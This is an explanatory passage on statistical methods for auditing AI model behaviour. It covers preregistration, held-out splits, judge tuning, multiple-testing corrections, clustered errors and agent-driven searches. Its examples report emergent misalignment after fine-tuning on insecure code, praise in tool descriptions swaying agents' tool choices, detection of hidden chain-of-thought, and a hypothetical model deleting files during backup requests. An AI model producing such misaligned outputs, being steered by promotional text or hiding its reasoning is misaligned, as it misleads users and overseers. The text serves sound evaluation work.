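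Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues, who first demonstrated it in 2025, asked fine-tuned models questions unrelated to code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley's team picked eight of these questions after the fact, for "showcasing interesting behavior". The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had preregistered (committed to in advance).

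The eight questions may really bring out the behaviour more than most questions do, so the 14-point gap isn't necessarily luck. The 6% rate also depends on what the 48 questions asked, but nobody chose them for their answers, so it is the better guide to how often similar questions would produce the behaviour.

Fresh prompts also give a more precise estimate of a source's average rate for the same number of runs. Suppose 5% of a large source's prompts have a true rate of 20%, the rest have a rate of 1%, and the evaluator can do 1,600 runs. Running 16 randomly drawn prompts 100 times each gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.35 for running 1,600 prompts once each. To test a pattern, the evaluator would keep only the new prompts that fit it, such as those that ask the model to free up disk space, and decide which ones fit before seeing any replies.

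New prompts from the same source still share its patterns. If a generator puts an impatient manager in every disk-space request, fresh prompts from it can't show whether the model responds to the request or to the manager. That is why it helps to have other people write a new family of scenarios. They need to know which behaviour to test, but if they know which earlier scenarios produced it, they will probably imitate them. The number of scenarios then matters more than the number of runs. If five scenarios are run 200 times each and give rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 2% and 60%, the average is 12.4%, but a sixth scenario could change that a lot.

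Researchers can use existing tests instead of writing a new family. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured emergent misalignment with 3,202 items from established benchmarks, covering eight behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. They left out any item on the same subject as the model's fine-tuning data, because a model trained on insecure code might write malware as a result of that training. This rule depends on the subject and not on the model's replies, so it can't favour a high or a low rate. But the items target particular kinds of misbehaviour, so the rates aren't comparable with those from Betley and colleagues' open questions. Domingues and colleagues therefore measure the change from the original model and compare it with the change in a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers.

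A claim about a training method needs new training runs as well as new prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, then repeated the fine-tuning with a second random seed. Two models became significantly misaligned both times, and three only once. Testing on more prompts would have given a better estimate for each trained model, but it couldn't have shown that results can vary between runs of the same training.

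### What to fix before opening the held-out data

Held-out data only stay independent if the results can't influence how the evaluator counts them. At least six things have to be settled first.

| Fix in advance | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Definition of the behaviour | The evaluator widens it to take in odd cases that turned up |
| Judge, with its model version and prompt | The evaluator keeps whichever judge gives the more striking rate |
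| Threshold | The evaluator moves the cut-off past a few borderline scores |
| Exclusions | The evaluator looks harder for faults in runs with unwelcome results |
| Unit of analysis | The evaluator counts actions because the number of runs looks small |
| Stopping rule | The evaluator stops when the rate happens to be high |

Even reasonable exclusions can change a rate a lot. Domingues and colleagues drop refusals when they measure hallucination, because a refusal makes no claim to check. They keep refusals when they measure dangerous content, because refusing is the right response. If a model refuses 50 of 100 requests and gives 10 bad answers, its rate is 20% with refusals dropped and 10% with them kept. They also fix their thresholds. On scales from 0 to 100, a reply counts as coherent above 50 and as misaligned below 30. They then check whether other thresholds would change the models'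 ranking, which is sensible as long as the main figure still uses the fixed thresholds.

The stopping rule is an easily overlooked source of bias. Suppose an evaluator runs a prompt until the first anomaly appears, on run N, and reports a rate of 1 in N. If the true rate is p, the average reported rate is −p × ln(p) ÷ (1 − p), which is 8% for a true rate of 2%. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this bias. So does planning to stop at the r-th anomaly, for some r of at least 2, and reporting (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1), where N is now the run on which the r-th anomaly appears.

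Preregistration means recording these decisions, with a date, before collecting or opening the data. Hardt (2015) objects in *The reusable holdout* that this is generally too restrictive for complex analysis, in which each result suggests the next question. That is a good argument against preregistering a search for anomalies, but a much weaker one against preregistering the count that follows, because by then the evaluator knows what to count.

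Wang (2026) ran such a study in *Advertising to Agents*, testing whether praise in a tool's description makes an AI agent more likely to pick that tool over another. After fixing the hypotheses and the analysis, Wang ran the study in 11 application areas, such as email and web search, and then once in three sealed areas that a random draw had set aside. The models were GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, though for budget reasons mini covered only some of the areas.

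Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini in the development areas, and by 35 and 31 in the sealed areas. The drop doesn't show that the development figures were inflated, because nano's effect ranged from 31 to 61 points across the 11 development areas, so the three sealed areas could easily average 35 without any inflation.

No single kind of praise had a significant effect in the sealed areas after correction for five tests. Wang gives these results little weight because the smallest effects the tests could reliably detect ranged from 16 to 26 points. That is reasonable for phrases about happy users, which had moved nano by only 6 points in development. It is less convincing for superlatives such as "world-class", which had moved the two models by 31 and 39 points, because the tests would probably have detected effects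 that large.

Wang also labels as post hoc the analyses devised after seeing the data. One of them separated two kinds of tool limit. Praise raised nano's picks of a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the task from 16% to 51%, but never led it to pick a tool that lacked the needed region or language. The preregistered analysis had pooled both kinds and found an effect of 13 points. In the sealed areas, the share of wrong picks for numeric limits rose from 5% to 31%. This result is encouraging, but Wang labels it post hoc too, because the plan did not include the split.

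The registration is a dated file in Wang's own project repository rather than an entry in an outside registry, so readers have to trust Wang's dates. Some results are also provisional, because the plan said to exclude any praise phrase that independent raters judged to contain a checkable claim, and the ratings weren't ready. Wang reports that keeping every phrase leads to the same verdicts.

### Tuning the judge's prompt

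Evaluators usually improve an AI judge by comparing its labels with human labels and rewriting its prompt where they disagree. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that the final agreement score is then too high, because a prompt can score well partly by suiting the particular texts in the labelled set. The researcher's choice of the best-scoring prompt therefore brings back the winner's curse, even though the judge model learns nothing from the labels.

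Suppose an evaluator writes 20 judge prompts that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 100 labelled transcripts. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 87% on average. In practice, prompts for the same judge tend to fail on the same transcripts, which makes the overstatement smaller.

In the guide's example, a judge rated the specificity of students' study goals from 0 to 2. It matched the expert's score on three of 10 conversations and scored the other seven one point too high. Agreement was 0.222, where 1 is perfect. One of the judge's explanations showed that it was also rewarding goals for being measurable. Fang and colleagues rewrote the prompt in response to such errors and eventually raised agreement to 0.894. The new prompt is very likely better, but a score obtained by fixing errors on a few conversations poorly predicts agreement on new ones.

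They recommend dividing the labelled data into three parts:

- **Explore (10–20%).** Researchers read the errors and rewrite the prompt as often as they like.
- **Select (40–60%).** They compare a fixed list of candidate prompts and choose one, with no more rewriting.
- **Evaluate (20–30%).** They measure the chosen prompt once and report that figure.

A judge that is less accurate than it appears can distort the anomaly rate. Suppose the judge finds all 32 anomalies in the 1,600 fresh runs but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It will flag about 48 runs, and the rate will appear to be 3% instead of 2%. An evaluator who had tuned the prompt until the judge made no mistakes on the labelled transcripts would see no reason to doubt the 16 false flags.

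These proportions are hard to apply to rare behaviour. If only 12 of 10,000 transcripts are anomalous, a quarter of the transcripts will contain about three anomalies, far too few to estimate how often the judge misses one. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the labelled set across categories, which here means adding anomalies from elsewhere. The evaluator then has to report the judge's error rates on anomalous and clean transcripts separately, because overall accuracy on a balanced set doesn't predict accuracy on data in which nearly everything is clean.

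### Near-duplicate prompts

Even a random split can fail if the data contain near-copies. Suppose a set of 1,000 prompts consists of 100 ideas, each paraphrased 10 times, and the model misbehaves often on five of the ideas. The evaluator searches half the prompts, notices that all five ideas mention backups, and then measures the rate on the backup prompts in the other half. The rate is high again because these prompts paraphrase the same five ideas. The evaluator has measured the rate correctly for those ideas but still doesn't know whether it would be high for a new idea that mentions backups.

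The remedy is to split the prompts by idea, so that all paraphrases of one idea fall on the same side. This requires a record of where each prompt came from. Schreiber and Goldstein built a set of 240 prompts to avoid the problem of the eight chosen questions. They wrote some prompts by hand, generated variations with a language model, and filtered the results by hand. A random split of such a set may put variations of one original on both sides.

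Robbani's four wordings are also near-copies of each other. One states a survey respondent's race and religion, and another puts almost the same sentence after a question. A head that works on three of the wordings will probably work on the fourth, so the split halves are the harder test.

### Using one held-out set repeatedly

Held-out data stop being held out once their results affect what the evaluator reports or measures next. Suppose an evaluator measures 20 candidate patterns on 100 held-out runs each, and the true rate is 2% for all of them. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 20 averages about 5%. If the evaluator reports only that one, or redefines the pattern and measures it again on the same runs, the winner's curse again biases the reported rate upward. Measuring the final pattern on a third set of data would fix this, as in the three-part split for judges.

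*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the bias from reusing held-out data can be. The paper describes a simulation with 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Half the points were held out. Since the labels were random, no method could predict them with a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the other half, kept those whose correlation in the held-out half had the same sign and was large enough, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy appeared to be over 63% in both halves. The analyst had used the held-out data only to check each feature, which many people would consider good practice.

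Using new data for every question avoids the bias, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They propose instead that the analyst access the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a figure from the discovery data, such as the anomaly rate in a cluster, and the algorithm calculates the same figure on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that the figure held up. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the held-out figure with random noise added, and one unit of a fixed budget is used up. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm returns no more results.

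This works because each answer reveals very little about individual held-out cases, so the analyst can't gradually adapt to their quirks. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

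Thresholdout is much less useful for rare anomalies. The experiment used a threshold of 4 percentage points, so a discovery rate of 3% would usually pass the check even if the held-out data contained no anomalies. A smaller tolerance τ needs far more data, because the required number of cases grows at least as fast as 1/τ². For a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, 1/τ² is a million. An evaluator who can rerun the model will usually do better with fresh runs for each new question. Thresholdout makes more sense for a large archive of user transcripts that nobody can reproduce.

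### The cost when the behaviour is rare

Held-out runs that test for a rare behaviour often contain no anomalies. If the true rate is p, the chance of this in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

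| Runs without an anomaly | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 150,000 | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |

For 20 runs, the bound is slightly below the 16% from the earlier Wilson interval, because that interval also allows for error in the other direction.

Estimating a low rate precisely takes more runs than ruling out a high one. The margin of error relative to the rate depends mainly on the number of anomalies observed, and a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 20% of the rate requires about 100. If the true rate is 0.12%, finding that many takes about 83,000 runs. Splitting existing transcripts in half also weakens the upper bound when no anomalies are found, because the bound from half the transcripts is twice as high as the bound from all of them.

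The bound also applies only to the population that the runs came from. If 16 prompts produce no anomalies in 100 runs each, their average rate is probably below 0.19%, but the bound for any one of them is 3%. Even if the 16 were drawn at random from a larger source, the result is compatible with the model misbehaving often on up to 17% of the source's prompts, because a draw of 16 can miss them all.

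## How is significance corrected when many patterns were examined?

An evaluator who listed every candidate pattern before seeing which transcripts were anomalous can run a valid significance test on all the transcripts, without holding any out, as long as they adjust the significance threshold for the number of patterns listed.

Suppose each candidate is a yes/no property of the prompt, such as asking the model to free up disk space. The null hypothesis is that anomalies are equally common with and without the property. If the evaluator tests m properties at the 5% level, none of them matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m. That is 23% for five properties, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. (A list that grows in response to the results needs other methods, such as those of Madras and colleagues.)

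### Familywise error and the false discovery rate

Let R be the number of null hypotheses the evaluator rejects, and V the number of those that were true. The familywise error rate is the chance that V is at least 1. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a more lenient standard, the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected value of V/R, with V/R counted as zero when R is zero.

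An evaluator who reports 20 patterns, one of them false, has made a familywise error, but only 5% of the reported patterns are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average false share over many repetitions of the study, so an FDR of 5% doesn't mean that at most 5% of a particular list is false. In a list of three patterns, for example, the false share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or all.

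If none of the candidates is real, every reported pattern is false and the FDR equals the familywise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is the same or lower, so a method that controls familywise error also controls the FDR, but a method that controls the FDR may not control familywise error. The first version of *The Granularity Gap* mistakenly described its FDR correction as controlling familywise error, and a later version fixed this.

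Familywise control suits a decision that one false pattern could make wrong, such as withholding a model from release if any pattern is confirmed. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the FDR for screening, where researchers follow up each lead and can tolerate a few false ones. Most searches for anomalous behaviour are screening.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold α by the number of tests, m, so the evaluator rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m. This keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below α. That chance can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances of a false positive, which is at most m × α/m = α. This holds however strongly the tests are correlated.

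The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with i × q/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Reject that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose an evaluator tests five properties and sets both α and q to 0.05.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Kept? | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Kept? |
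|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.008 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | No | 0.05 | No |

Bonferroni keeps two patterns and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. The last step of Benjamini–Hochberg can keep a pattern whose p-value is above its own limit, as long as a larger p-value is within its limit. If the third and fourth p-values had been 0.035 and 0.038, the evaluator would still keep both patterns, because 0.038 is below the fourth limit of 0.04, even though 0.035 is above the third limit of 0.03.

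The limits come from estimating what share of the passing patterns are false. If all m null hypotheses were true, a threshold of t would let through about m × t of them by chance, so if k patterns pass, the estimated false share is m × t/k. When four of five patterns pass at t = 0.03, the estimate is 5 × 0.03/4, or 3.75%, which is acceptable. When all five pass at t = 0.2, it is 5 × 0.2/5, or 20%, which is too high. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure keeps as many patterns as possible while holding this estimate at or below q.

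Their proof requires the p-values of the true null hypotheses to be independent. Overlapping properties, such as mentioning backups and mentioning old backups, don't meet that condition. Later proofs cover some kinds of positive correlation, but not every kind of dependence.

The choice between the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg methods can decide a study's main conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial that had compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The trial's report had claimed a substantial reduction in deaths, based on an uncorrected p-value of 0.0095. Under Bonferroni, the limit is 0.0033, so three outcomes are significant and mortality is not. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, four outcomes are significant, including mortality, because the limit for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.0133. Evaluators therefore need to choose the method before they see the p-values.

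### The max-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni is needlessly strict when candidates overlap. If ten properties pick out the same transcripts, the evaluator has in effect done one test, but Bonferroni still divides the significance threshold by ten. A max-statistic permutation test avoids this by estimating from the data how large the biggest chance result tends to be. Brain-imaging researchers have long used it for voxels, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a primer on the method.

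For anomalies, it works as follows:

1. For each property, calculate the gap between the anomaly rates with and without it.
2. Shuffle the anomaly labels among the transcripts, leaving the properties where they are.
3. Recalculate every gap and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times.
5. For each property, count the shuffles whose largest gap was at least as big as that property's real gap. Add 1 to the count and divide by B + 1 to get the corrected p-value.

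If a property has a gap of 12 points, and 299 of 9,999 shuffles produce a largest gap of 12 points or more, its corrected p-value is 300/10,000, or 0.03.

*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains why the largest value is enough. A set of tests contains a false positive only if the largest null result exceeds the threshold. A threshold that the largest chance result exceeds 5% of the time therefore keeps familywise error at 5%. Each shuffle also applies to all the properties at once, which preserves the overlap between them. Ten identical properties would always have the same gap, so the threshold would be the same as for one.

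When groups differ in size, raw gaps in the small groups can set too high a threshold for the rest. A property that applies to only 10 transcripts will often show a 20-point gap by chance, while one that applies to half of a large set rarely will. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes converting each result to a p-value instead and recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

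### Why the gap stays inflated

All these methods change which patterns count as significant, but they leave the measured gaps unchanged. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) applies two such corrections to a score for hidden reasoning and notes that "correction changes no point estimate".

Correction can make the reported gaps less accurate. Suppose a property raises the anomaly rate from 20% to 30%, and the evaluator has 100 transcripts with it and 100 without. The measured gap will vary around the true gap of 10 points with a standard error of about 6. To be significant at 5%, it has to reach about 12 points, which happens 37% of the time, and the average gap in those cases is 16 points. If the property is one of 50 on a list, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.1%, and the gap has to reach about 20 points. That happens only 5%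 of the time, and although the corrected p-value is valid, the average gap in those cases is 23 points, more than twice the true one.

Evaluators can widen the confidence intervals to allow for selection. If R of m patterns pass Benjamini–Hochberg at level q, giving each an interval with confidence 1 − Rq/m keeps the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value to about q. At q = 0.05, the confidence level rises from 95% to 96% if four of five patterns pass, and to 99.9% if one of 50 passes. But each interval is still centred on the inflated gap. To get an unbiased estimate, the evaluator has to measure the pattern again on held-out data.

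### JANUS

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines a screen for chance patterns with a held-out check in a procedure called JANUS. The paper applies JANUS to wrong answers, but it would work the same way for anomalies.

The auditor starts with a fixed list of L yes/no properties of the test questions and randomly splits the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set. The gap for a property is the error rate on questions with that property minus the error rate on the rest.

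JANUS then creates K decoys from the discovery set, each by picking a property at random and shuffling its yes/no labels among the questions. Each decoy has the same group sizes as the real property but no connection with the errors, so its gap is due to chance.

For any threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties with a gap of at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys. The estimated false discovery proportion is:

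(L/K) × D(τ) ÷ max(1, R(τ))

Suppose 10 real properties and 200 decoys are tested, and six properties and 10 decoys pass. Since 10/200, or 5%, of the decoys passed, we would expect 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 real properties to pass by chance. An estimated 0.5/6, or 8.3%, of the properties that passed are therefore false positives. The reasoning is the same as for Benjamini–Hochberg, with the share of decoys that pass in place of the p-value threshold.

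JANUS tries each real property's gap as the threshold and chooses the smallest for which the estimate is at most 10%. Properties that pass go on to the held-out set. JANUS confirms one only if both groups have enough questions and the gap is at least 10 points in the same direction as before.

Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on a task where they knew what it should find. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for renewal codes hidden in linked tables, and made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. The model got 58 of 160 questions wrong. With 80 questions in each set, JANUS confirmed six of the ten candidate properties.

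| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery gap (points) | Held-out gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lookup chain | 65% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable rows | 70% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
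| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50% | −25 | −30 |

The first five are one finding, because they all involve the long chain. In several of these errors, the model stopped partway and returned a vendor's key instead of the code. The three largest discovery gaps all shrank on the held-out questions and the three smallest all grew, as expected from regression to the mean.

JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the model got 66 of 150 wrong, and none of seven properties passed the discovery stage. On LongBench v2, whose questions are about long documents, it got 59 of 115 wrong, and none of 41 properties passed. SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with many errors, still found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2.

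Standard methods did about as well as the decoys. In the controlled audit, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties as the decoys at q = 0.10 and two at q = 0.05, while a max-statistic test at the 5% level selected three. All these selections passed the held-out check, and no method selected anything on either benchmark. Only four of the ten properties had an uncorrected p-value of 0.05 or less in the discovery set. The other two that JANUS confirmed must have had p-values between 0.05 and 0.06, since Benjamini–Hochberg's limit for the sixth of ten is 0.06 at q = 0.10. Most of the evidence for those two comes from the held-out questions.

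### False reports from too few decoys

JANUS does worse than Benjamini–Hochberg when there is no real pattern to find. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in each audit 50,000 times to remove any real pattern, then counted how often each method still reported one. Both methods used a 10% limit.

| Audit | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, confirmed | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, confirmed |
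|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The high figure for LongBench v2 comes from having 41 properties and only 100 decoys. If the largest gap belongs to a real property, no decoy reaches it, so the estimated false discovery proportion is zero. A real property would have the largest gap by chance 41/141, or 29%, of the time if all 141 gaps were equally likely to be the largest. Ties and overlapping properties probably explain why the actual figure is lower. With 1,000 decoys, JANUS selected something in 9.8% of the shuffled audits and confirmed something in 3.7%.

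Repantis and colleagues say that JANUS does not guarantee an FDR below 10%. The held-out check removes many false patterns but can also remove true ones, so it doesn't provide a guarantee either. An auditor who can calculate valid p-values has little reason to prefer decoys.

### Candidates that were tried and dropped

A separate analysis of LongBench v2, with a different split and 34 candidate properties, shows how a long list can make a chance result look convincing. Twenty of the properties had a discovery gap of at least 10 points. With 57 discovery questions and an error rate near 50%, chance alone would produce roughly 15 to 20 such gaps.

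Only one of the 20 properties, the density of entity phrases, had a larger gap in error rate than 95% of the decoys. Questions with a high density had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. The difference was 5 points on the held-out questions, so the property failed the check.

The smallest of the 34 properties' p-values in the discovery set was 0.00825. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both multiply it by 34 here, which gives 0.28. If Repantis and colleagues had reported this property alone, readers would have seen a p-value below 0.01. Correcting for only the 20 properties with large gaps would have given 0.17, which is too low because the other 14 could equally have produced a striking result.

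The results in the earlier example of five p-values change in the same way if the evaluator actually tested 20 properties and dropped 15 with p-values above 0.2. Bonferroni's limit becomes 0.0025, so only the p-value of 0.001 passes. Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps only that one, because its limit for the second-smallest p-value is now 0.005.

Some excluded patterns don't have to count in the correction. Repantis and colleagues left out a MuSiQue property that was true of 141 of the 150 questions, because the other nine were too few for a comparison. They based that decision on group size, not errors, so it didn't favour properties with large gaps. Candidates that an evaluator drops before opening the test data don't count either. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to propose differences between two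 models from one set of responses, then tests the proposals on responses to other prompts and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to those tests.

The count of tests should include different ways of measuring as well as different patterns. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* gives this advice for brain imaging, where researchers may correct for the number of locations but forget that they also tried several measures. An evaluator who tries 34 properties with three judges and two cut-offs has run 204 tests. An automated search can involve many more. Ten yes/no properties define 1,160 groups if the algorithm may combine up to three of them, each either present or absent. The max-statistic test can correct for such a search if the evaluator repeats the whole search after each shuffle.

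Researchers have to decide which tests to correct together. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used 720 tests to compare language models' answers under different personas. Five differences were significant before a Bonferroni correction and two after it. The researchers corrected within each persona group, such as sex or ethnicity, because they did not intend to compare across groups. That is defensible for a claim about one group, but a claim that the models show bias somewhere draws on all 720 tests and needs a correction that covers them all. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* groups its tests by the claim they support, which is sensible if the researchers settle the claims in advance.

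### Why failing to confirm a pattern does not show its absence

JANUS would have missed most moderate patterns in these audits. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern and a 40% error rate outside it.

| Simulated audit | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
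| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

If a property of the LongBench v2 questions really raised the error rate from 40% to 55%, JANUS would have failed to confirm it about 96% of the time. The empty result is therefore almost no evidence against a difference of that size.

More questions would help only for patterns with a true gap above the 10-point minimum. With enough held-out data, the measured gap settles close to the true one, so a smaller true gap will nearly always fail that check. Repantis and colleagues' planning formula gives about 280 held-out questions for an 80% chance of passing it when the true gap is 15 points, and about 1,700 when the true gap is 12 points. The pattern would also have to survive the discovery stage.

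The same caution applies to the entity-phrase property, whose held-out gap of 5 points came from only 58 questions. Even with two groups of equal size, the 95% interval would run from about 31 points fewer errors to 21 points more. Chance probably inflated the original 36-point gap, but the true difference could be zero or quite large.

To argue that a pattern is absent, an evaluator needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter. Without one, the evaluator can at least report how large a difference the audit could have detected. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether models do better on the published form of a benchmark question than on other forms, measured this by planting advantages of known size in its data. With fewer than 200 original questions, the audit could detect nothing. Its rule against false claims made it "a strict filter" but "a weak detector",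 so the researchers registered a larger one.

### Why runs that share a prompt are not independent

Every method above can fail badly if the evaluator treats repeated runs of a prompt as separate evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs 40 prompts 50 times each, and 20 of the prompts mention backups. Two prompts cause an anomaly half the time for reasons unrelated to backups, and the other 38 never do.

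The evaluator has only 40 prompts, and two of them produce all the anomalies. There is a 49% chance that both fall on the same side. If they do, the evaluator will see about 50 anomalies in 1,000 runs on that side and none in 1,000 on the other. A test that wrongly treats the 2,000 runs as independent gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for a billion candidates.

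The remedy is to shuffle whole prompts, keeping all 50 runs of each prompt together. This gives a p-value of about 0.49, the chance that two bad prompts land on the same side. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* has a similar rule for brain scans. If a person's successive scans are correlated, researchers who want to draw conclusions about people in general should shuffle people rather than scans.

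Runs of one prompt can be independent trials of that prompt. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) assumes this for code-writing models. It found no sign that a run's position in the series affected its result, though its checks could not detect a provider returning the same stored reply every time. When the claim is about prompts in general, runs of the same prompt are not independent, because they share that prompt's anomaly rate.

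*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. For related questions, it recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and every reply to them in one group. One of its test sets had 195 prompt identifiers but only 75 distinct prompts.

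A real effect can remain detectable when each prompt counts as one unit. *The Granularity Gap* ran a second test this way and still found a clear difference between three generations of Gemini models.

Asking a judge to score the same transcript repeatedly adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

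Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and says that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test has a Type I error rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard intervals can fail for clustered questions in small evaluations.

Published reports don't always give enough detail for readers to make these corrections. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the rate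 per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

Kaur asks evaluators to report what they count as one trial, how many responses they collected per prompt, and how correlated those responses were. One trial may include many prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, and repeating it means starting again with a different person or random seed.

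## How can errors be controlled when an AI agent searches adaptively?

The corrections in the previous section start from a list of candidate patterns that the evaluator wrote before looking at the anomalies. An AI agent that searches for patterns has no such list, because it sends prompts to the target model, reads the replies, proposes a pattern, tests it, and uses the result to decide what to try next.

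Suppose an agent sees a model delete files in two replies to requests about backups. The agent proposes that such requests cause deletions and tests this on 30 new prompts. The result is weak, but the few deletions all involve old backups, so the agent narrows the pattern to old backups and tests again. Nobody knows in advance how many patterns the agent will test, and each one depends on earlier results. An evaluator can't list every pattern the agent might have proposed, because the agent can propose anything that fits in a sentence. Correcting only for the patterns it reports would be too lenient.

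### How often agents report false patterns

Madras and colleagues measured how often such searches go wrong on five tasks. In each, an agent looked for kinds of prompt that push a behaviour's rate above or below a baseline.

| Task | What the agent looks for | Typical baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Dishes whose recipe is shorter in English than in French | 10% of recipes |
| Hedging | Contested topics on which the model uses no hedging words | 33% of replies |
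| Cats | Prompts that produce orange cats when no colour is specified | 20% of images |
| Handedness | Activities that the model shows people doing right-handed | 90% of images |
| Symmetry | Half-drawn patterns that the model mirrors well or badly | 90% success |

The agents ran on Gemini, GPT and Claude models and used five search methods from earlier research. None of the methods included a significance test, so the agents relied on their own judgement or the raw rates to declare a pattern. The table gives the average estimated false discovery rate (FDR).

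| Method | How it searches | FDR, text tasks | FDR, image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the target model to describe its own behaviour | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Uniform probing | Spreads prompts evenly over fixed categories | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Repeated-sample probing | Runs fewer prompts several times each | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive red teaming | Writes new edge cases after reading earlier replies | 0.45 | 0.51 |
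| Investigator agent | Keeps a log of all replies and plans from it | 0.27 | 0.53 |

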